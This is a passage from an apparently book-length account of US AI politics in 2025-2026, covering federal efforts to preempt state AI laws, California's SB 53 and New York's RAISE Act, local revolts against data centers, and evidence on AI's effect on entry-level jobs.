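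Complying with fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reports would also cost money, and the burden would be heaviest for start-ups, as critics had said of Altman's proposed licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In testimony to Congress, he called it a "learning period" that would give new companies some breathing space, as Congress had given internet commerce in 1998 and commercial space flight in 2004.

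Another argument against state laws was competition with China. OpenAI cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that the American lead was narrow. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law would slow down only American companies. This is a serious argument against any rule that delays research, but a much weaker one against a law that only requires a company to publish its safety plans.

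The bill counts also overstate the patchwork of state laws. Frazier and Thierer's *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) put the total at a thousand by early May, while a different tracker in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) put it at nearly 600 in the same month. Most bills fail, and most of the hundreds that states have enacted either set up study committees and the like or put no duties on anyone who builds or uses AI, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Still, the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that a moratorium would have blocked, as Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports, and the number was rising.

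### Ninety-nine to one

Congress nearly gave OpenAI far more protection from state AI laws than it had asked for. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years (quoted in Hung, 2026). This would have covered facial recognition and software for decisions about hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

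The moratorium was in a section about modernising federal computer systems, as Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no had she known. Her no vote would have defeated the entire bill.

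The Senate took up the package under budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. The tactic backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Only $500 million of the money was new, but opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme. That risk gave even governors with no opinion about AI a reason to oppose the moratorium.

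The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, among other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Lobbyists for Amazon and Google also pressed the Senate for it, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, backed it in public. The industry was not united, as Amodei of Anthropic opposed it. Trump never took a specific position. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, said he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

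Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican with close ties to Nashville's music industry, tried to save the moratorium at the end of June. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not unduly burden AI systems, and 140 advocacy groups protested that companies could use this vague wording to challenge "nearly any state law in court". *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that the podcaster Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, said he phoned Blackburn. On the evening of 30 June she abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, after four the next morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only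 vote to keep it, possibly by mistake.

That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky were all resisting the moratorium. If the Democrats voted together, one more Republican would have given opponents a majority. Once the sponsors knew they had lost, they had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is better evidence that almost no senator wanted voters to see them defending it, and that reluctance mattered most to the companies in the months that followed.

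### An alliance that agreed on one thing

The companies had expected objections from Democrats and consumer groups, but not from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general (figures from Cantwell's office, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). These officials were defending their own power to make and enforce laws. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium. Heritage's Daniel Cochrane, writing for Fox News, warned that it could end state protections for children and workers (Cochrane (2025), *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*).

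Bannon and Davis opposed the companies themselves. Davis told Bannon's audience to phone their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Hawley had complained in similar terms about Schumer's forum two years earlier. AP traced much of this hostility to a grievance unrelated to AI, conservatives' belief that social media firms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Thierer, whose idea had just been defeated, agreed that Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" had decided the outcome.

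Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media objected that states would lose the power to regulate products children were already using, and unions wanted states free to protect workers. AI safety groups focused on more powerful systems. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said company heads had admitted they could not control what they were building, yet demanded immunity from oversight. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has attacked the concentration of wealth and political power in a few AI companies. In September 2026 he and Bannon appeared at a conference Tegmark's institute held in Washington.

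The members of this alliance agreed on little besides opposing the moratorium. Greene wanted states to keep control of AI permanently. Blackburn was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed strong national protections for children and privacy. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who lobbied against the moratorium, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. Cochrane said that all conservatives wanted to beat China and differed only on how. Sanders was preparing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which is hard to reconcile with winning a race to build it. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) wrote of the conference that it was still unclear what action the shared anger would lead to.

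An alliance like this can stop a bill more easily than it can pass one, because its members only need to agree that a bill is bad to stop it.

### The defense bill and the December order

By August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing a second attempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Trump now openly joined the effort, declaring in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026). Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an unpopular provision can sometimes pass with it.

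The same people objected. Greene repeated that states must keep their right to regulate. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group whose polls had found that voters opposed preemption, blamed Sacks, calling him a representative of Big Tech with interests far from those of Trump's voters. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes Republicans as openly split by late November. According to Particle.news' *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill*, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, then dropped preemption from the defense bill for lack of consensus, and his Senate counterpart, John Thune, called the idea controversial.

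Having failed twice in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March proposals that preemption would need an act of Congress. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, grant money and federal agencies. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the details:

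- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
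- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law forces a model to alter truthful answers. The theory was that such a law makes companies deceive their customers, which federal law forbids.

The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to produce false results. It was a clever target, since few of the conservatives who had fought the moratorium would want to defend an antidiscrimination law.

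Each of these methods had limits. The main constitutional argument was that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, which is for Congress to regulate. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states, so a law's effects elsewhere do not automatically make it invalid. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, pointed out that lawsuits can tackle only one law at a time. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on a suit that Musk's xAI had brought. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list. Attorneys general from 22 states, two of them Republicans, objected to the communications commission's part in the plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

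The order had more effect as a threat. MultiState reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills because they feared losing broadband money, and that the White House directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. State AI legislation still increased overall in 2026, with members of both parties introducing bills.

### The laws that survived

California and New York went ahead regardless. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report how they assessed those risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to the authorities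 within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism, or forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It mostly turns promises like those the companies made at the White House in 2023 into legal duties. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments, and Meta and several trade groups lobbied against the bill. The extra cost was small for companies that already published safety plans, so the resistance had more to do with who made the rules than with what they required.

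New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. Its sponsor, state assemblyman Alex Bores, later became Leading the Future's first target when he ran for Congress. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the bill barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the bar on release, cut the maximum fine to $3 million, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker act but still asked for a federal law.

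Hochul signed the act within days of Trump's order. The companies had softened both laws but had not stopped either. Illinois later added its own frontier safety law.

### What the companies offered in return

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development and from punishing a developer when someone else used its model unlawfully. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress to require age checks and to shield households from the electricity costs of new data centers.

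City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called this a step in the right direction, but "far too little, far too late". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework was a non-binding list. Its biggest gap was on frontier safety. The White House's proposal would have overridden SB 53 and the RAISE Act and replaced them only with a call for national security agencies to understand frontier models well enough to plan for the dangers. It ruled out any new regulator. Blackburn had published a rival draft two days earlier. According to Alston & Bird (2026), her draft differed from the framework on copyright and developers' liability and would have repealed Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

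When Congress has overridden state laws in the past, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, but the 2025 moratorium included no replacement. Thierer's precedents offer little support for the moratorium because both were much narrower than a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law about a technology. The 1998 law stopped new internet taxes, at first for three years, and left states free to protect online shoppers. The 2004 law restricted a federal agency's rules for the safety of space passengers, while that agency continued to license launches to protect everyone else.

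This made the moratorium very hard to defend in public. Opponents could name laws that people would lose, such as Tennessee's protections for musicians or rules on robocalls and deepfakes, while supporters could offer lower legal bills for technology companies and an advantage over China that nobody could measure. Supporters also could not credibly promise that Congress would act later, because it had passed no major technology rules in decades. Blackburn told the Senate that the federal government had failed to protect children and copyright, and that the states had done so instead. The companies had also weakened their own case by telling Congress throughout 2023 that AI needed rules.

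On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that, unlike earlier attempts, offered federal rules in return for overriding state laws. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left laws on their use in place. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the thresholds were revenue above $500 million and a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California had used in SB 53.

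Two more Democrats and two more Republicans helped release the draft, which suggests that a real offer made preemption easier to support, but the offer did not win enough support. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said the bill would turn the minimum that states now set into a maximum. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it within two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Conservatives noticed that it had nothing on children, an issue Obernolte planned to handle in a separate bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

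The companies and many Republicans had the opposite complaint. The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, which is what most state AI laws do, so it would have removed only a small part of the patchwork. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* describes both sets of objections, which were difficult to meet together. Extending the bill to uses of AI would have lost the Democratic votes it needed, and dropping preemption would have left the industry with audits and fines but nothing in return. By August more than 250 state lawmakers had opposed federal efforts to override their laws, and Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) urged Congress to legislate on safety first and leave preemption for later. The next bill, which Senate negotiators drafted in September, again included preemption, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would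 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

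## Opposition to data centers, 2025 to 2026

While Congress argued over who should regulate AI models, residents were blocking some of the data centers that train and run them. A company can release a model without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but a large data center usually needs rezoning, environmental permits and a new grid connection, and its developer often wants a tax break too. Local officials make many of these decisions at public meetings. Residents can attend in large numbers, vote the officials out or, in some places, collect enough signatures to force a referendum on the decision. Preemption would not have helped the companies much here, since even the White House's March 2026 framework left zoning to local governments.

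### What a data center brings to a town

The developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, for OpenAI and the software company Oracle to operate. It would cover 670 acres and need about 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). At full load, the campus would use more electricity than all the homes in Wisconsin use on average.

People who live near a new data center get years of construction traffic, then noise from cooling equipment and backup generators. The finished building needs few staff, so it brings few permanent jobs. Construction does employ many people temporarily, which is why unions of electricians, plumbers and carpenters tend to support the projects.

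A data center can also bring in a lot of tax revenue, but many states have waived much of it. Ohio forecast that its tax exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025 and $142 million in fiscal 2026. The cost was $554 million in 2024 and then nearly $1.6 billion, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break*. Governor Mike DeWine stopped offering the exemption to new projects, but he still thought the roughly $37 billion of data center investment in 2024 and 2025 had been worthwhile. That depends on how much of the investment would have come to Ohio without the exemption, which nobody knows.

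The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, says data center subsidies cost Texas and Virginia more than $1 billion a year each, and that at least 14 states don't disclose what theirs cost. Lawmakers in at least 25 states tried to cut these subsidies in 2026, and eight states did. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said rural voters had noticed that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centers.

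### Electricity bills and water

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. A utility that builds power lines and substations for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers, unless regulators make the data center pay. Data centers can also make demand grow faster than supply, which raises the price for everyone who buys from the same market.

The clearest measured effect is in PJM, the grid that serves Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to those payments for the year starting in June 2025, or 63% of the total. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the added amount comes to roughly $140 a person, although businesses pay part of it.

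A large customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024. The cost of replacing old lines and recovering from storms and wildfires mattered more in those years, so the popular claim that data centers explain rising bills nationwide is wrong for that period. Worry about the next few years is better founded, because Fortune (2026) cites a projected rise of 6% to 29% in wholesale electricity prices by 2030. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by about 3% to 15%.

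Claims about water are often more exaggerated. The same laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or about 0.1% of what public water systems withdraw. According to a widely repeated 2024 estimate, writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used about a bottle of water. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. Google didn't count the water that power plants use, and its typical request may be shorter than an email, but these differences can't account for most of the roughly 2,000-fold gap.

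Water can still be a serious local problem. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day, among other limits. That is about what 6,000 Americans use at home, and a small town could struggle to supply it in a dry summer. Developers can recycle the cooling water, but doing so often takes more electricity.

### Counting the cancelled projects

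Organised opposition to data centers began before most Americans had heard of the issue. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials during a fight over a data center, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). By spring 2025, at least 142 groups in 24 states opposed data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The number of groups reached 396 by the end of the year and 833 by the end of March 2026.

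Three organisations publish counts of the projects these groups have affected. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, includes projects that are only delayed. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) includes only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition, and draws on public officials, regulatory filings and local news. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports the third count, from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct.

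| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | January–September 2026 | – | $260 billion |
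| Heatmap | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), and the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Heatmap's figure for the summer is twice Relae's, although both count cancellations. Any dollar total is uncertain because developers choose what to announce, and only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low for that reason. Data Center Watch's method has a different weakness. Exponent pointed out that several large projects in Data Center Watch's first report had met no opposition from local groups, and that the developers had moved their plans to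 nearby sites.

The counts also seem to show different trends. Data Center Watch's totals fell in the second quarter of 2026, while the cancellations Heatmap counted sped up in the third. Both can be accurate, since a project that opponents delay in February may not be canceled until August. Over a longer period, Heatmap's count rose from two cancellations in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

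Opposition made building data centers slower and riskier, but it didn't stop the boom. Relae's 16 cancellations were about half a percent of the more than 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in August 2026, although at $4 billion each they were large ones. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the main markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of the year, with only 1.4% of it vacant. Many projects were also late for reasons other than opposition. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, partly because of power shortages and slow permits.

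### New York and Texas call a halt

By early 2026, opposition to data centers had reached state legislatures. Lawmakers in 14 states introduced bills for a statewide moratorium in the first quarter, and Maine's came within one House vote of succeeding.

New York acted first. In June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July Governor Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act seven months earlier, issued a narrower executive order. It pauses some state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul said this would take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes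 that the order has no fixed deadline and exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine or education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order is not a blanket ban on construction.

New York gave up little at the time of the order because it had very few large data centers, as Izaguirre (2026) pointed out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*. But developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*.

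Texas was a bigger surprise because its governor, Greg Abbott, is a Republican and the state had courted the industry. On 3 August, he halted approvals until regulators could audit every data center waiting to join the grid (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). About 300 large projects faced delays. Many others were outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes this as one of a series of escalating steps before the November election.

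Polls help explain the haste. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026, about seven in ten opposed having one near home. The polls asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than these figures suggest. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure for opposition, but a governor who halted new data centers was still siding with most voters.

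The pressure seems to have come more from voters than from campaigns. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said data centers "weren't on our radar" in August 2025, but voters kept bringing them up (WNYC, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026). Trump, by contrast, criticized communities that refuse data centers, saying they "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026).

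### The Ohio memo

Senate Republicans were more worried than Trump. On 18 August their campaign arm, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, sent leading AI companies a private memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". Senator Jon Husted was defending his Ohio seat against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who called him "the face of data centers" in advertisements. In the memo, the committee described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and blamed their "toxic brand", according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026). It told the companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". If Husted lost and data centers got the blame, the committee warned, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one", as quoted in Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026).

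The committee had reasons to exaggerate. It wanted the companies to spend money to improve their image, which would help Husted, and a party with a weak candidate gains from having someone else to blame. The memo called the race a dead heat when two Fox News polls had Brown ahead by eight points, and Husted lost in November. But the party that had tried hardest to protect AI companies from state laws was now telling them they were a burden, and doing so in private, where it had no voters to please. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, responded to the memo by calling the situation a "powder keg" and saying the AI industry had failed at the basics of selling itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

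### What the companies offered

Companies had been making offers for months. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, replenish more water than it used, train local workers and stop asking for local property tax cuts. In March it joined Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI in signing a White House pledge to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades their data centers needed. Like the safety commitments of 2023, the pledge was voluntary. Some local benefits were far more tangible, such as the $50,000 bonuses that teachers in one Louisiana parish stood to receive.

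Under political pressure, Republicans in Ohio took a harder line on data centers. After Brown's advertisements started, Husted proposed a bill to encourage states to make companies pay for their own power, according to WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's candidate for governor, called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025 but later wanted the companies to cover the electricity bills of people living nearby.

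To keep a promise about electricity bills, a company may build its own gas-fired power plant. It then takes less from the grid and puts less pressure on prices, but the neighbours have to live with the plant. At a packed hearing in the Ohio village of Millersport, union leaders said a data center would bring good jobs. Residents groaned because the union leaders had come from Columbus and would not have to breathe the fumes.

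### Wilmington and the November votes

In Wilmington, Ohio, a small number of people stopped a $6 billion data center. A developer wanted to build it on four parcels of land, which the city rezoned from rural residential to light industrial. By late February 2026 a group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development was collecting signatures to overturn the change. It needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the people who had voted in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529 on 20 March, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Only about 3,200 people had voted in that election, so a few hundred households could force a vote on the rezoning. On 3 November voters rejected the new zoning for all four parcels, so the land stayed residential and the developer could not build there.

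Residents do not always succeed in blocking a data center. Petitioners in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax deal for a data center was not open to a referendum. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after a local vote against it. According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled.

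Voters almost always opposed data centers when the question reached the ballot. All six places that voted before November chose limits. Port Washington, where Vantage had planned its campus, voted by 66% to 34% to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted by 86% to 14% in June to ban data centers, stopping a project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

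On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including 17 full or partial bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centers above 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

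Ballotpedia's 40 of 41 is the most complete count, but other reports gave different totals, such as at least 38 or over 30. The lower figures probably came from incomplete results or narrower definitions. Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory, for example, which leaves 31 binding ones. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) counted towns, and there are fewer towns than measures because Wilmington alone accounts for four of the 40. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers, which could exclude one like Harwood's.

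Forty out of 41 still overstates how hostile the country is to data centers, because measures mostly reach the ballot where a project has already made people angry, and many places have no such project. But opposition was not much weaker across Ohio as a whole, where 71% of residents polled by Bowling Green State University in October favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction.

There is little sign that the companies' offers changed these votes. All 21 Ohio measures went against data centers, even though the industry and Republican candidates had promised over the summer that residents would not pay for the power. The offers may have worked better on councils, which can bargain over terms, than on voters, who can only answer yes or no. They may also have narrowed some defeats. Ruling that out would require comparing towns that received offers with similar towns that did not.

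### Fear of AI, or bills and land

Many national commentators think opposition to data centers is really about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers a proxy for how citizens feel about the technology, and Axios reports that AI executives and leading Republicans privately agree. On this view, people who worry about their jobs or the power of a few billionaires vote against data centers because they can't vote on AI directly.

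Concern about AI does not explain the timing of the opposition very well. It has hardly changed in Pew's surveys since 2023, while data center cancellations rose from two that year to 25 in 2025. Over the same period, the projects grew in number and size. Residents also fight wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which Heatmap tracks alongside data centers, even though these do not raise fears of job loss. The new local rules limit power, land and water use, and rarely mention AI. The common complaints in Data Center Watch's first report were all local.

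Of the 27 measures that voters approved against data centers, 20 were bans or temporary halts, and only one, in Perry, Ohio, called for financial guarantees from developers. The lack of compromises is partly due to opponents having written many of the measures, but voters still approved bans readily. If the objections had been only about electricity bills, a believable promise to pay those bills should have settled many of them. Noise and lost farmland explain some of the support for bans, since money can't fully make up for them. Distrust probably explains more, because a promise to pay for power in ten years depends on the company keeping its word, and most Americans already doubted that AI companies would act responsibly.

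Local burdens therefore best explain why and where the fights began. The wider dislike of AI made them harder to settle, because residents had little faith in the companies' promises, and made it safe for politicians to halt construction.

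## Job losses and harm to children, 2025 to 2026

Most Americans will never live near a large data center, but people across the country worried that AI would take jobs and that chatbots were harming children. These two worries led to very different kinds of opposition.

### Forecasts of mass unemployment

The best-known forecast of job losses came from an AI company. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He accused AI companies and the government of sugar-coating the danger. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay.

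Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to 20%, the upper end of Amodei's forecast. About 100 million Americans do white-collar work, broadly defined. If a fifth of them hold entry-level jobs, losing half of those jobs would put 10 million people out of work and raise unemployment from the 4% of mid-2025 to about 10%. At 20%, about 27 million more people would be unemployed than in mid-2025. That is more than the 20 million entry-level jobs in this estimate, so AI would have to replace many experienced workers too.

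Other executives made similar predictions. Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. They all had a commercial interest in the question. Investors will pay more for a product that replaces an office worker than for one that edits emails, and Huang sells chips to companies that don't want to alarm their employees.

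### Hiring and layoffs

The best evidence of an effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll firm, to track employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after generative AI spread in late 2022. Employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew.

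Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, and technology firms were ending a long hiring spree, so the timing proves little by itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same firm, since a firm's general troubles should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The gap remained, even when they left out technology firms. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in data on 285,000 US firms. Firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff afterwards than firms that didn't, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than firing more.

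Economists who looked at the whole labor market found very little effect from AI. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. In June 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, still argued that there was no evidence of AI eliminating jobs and that it was creating them.

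These findings are compatible. The United States has about 160 million workers, of whom perhaps 12 million are aged 22 to 25. If a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall amounts to about 300,000 jobs, or 0.2% of all employment. That is far too small to show up in national figures, though computer science graduates and their parents would readily notice it. The studies use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have become much more capable since then, so the small effects are weak evidence about the next few years.

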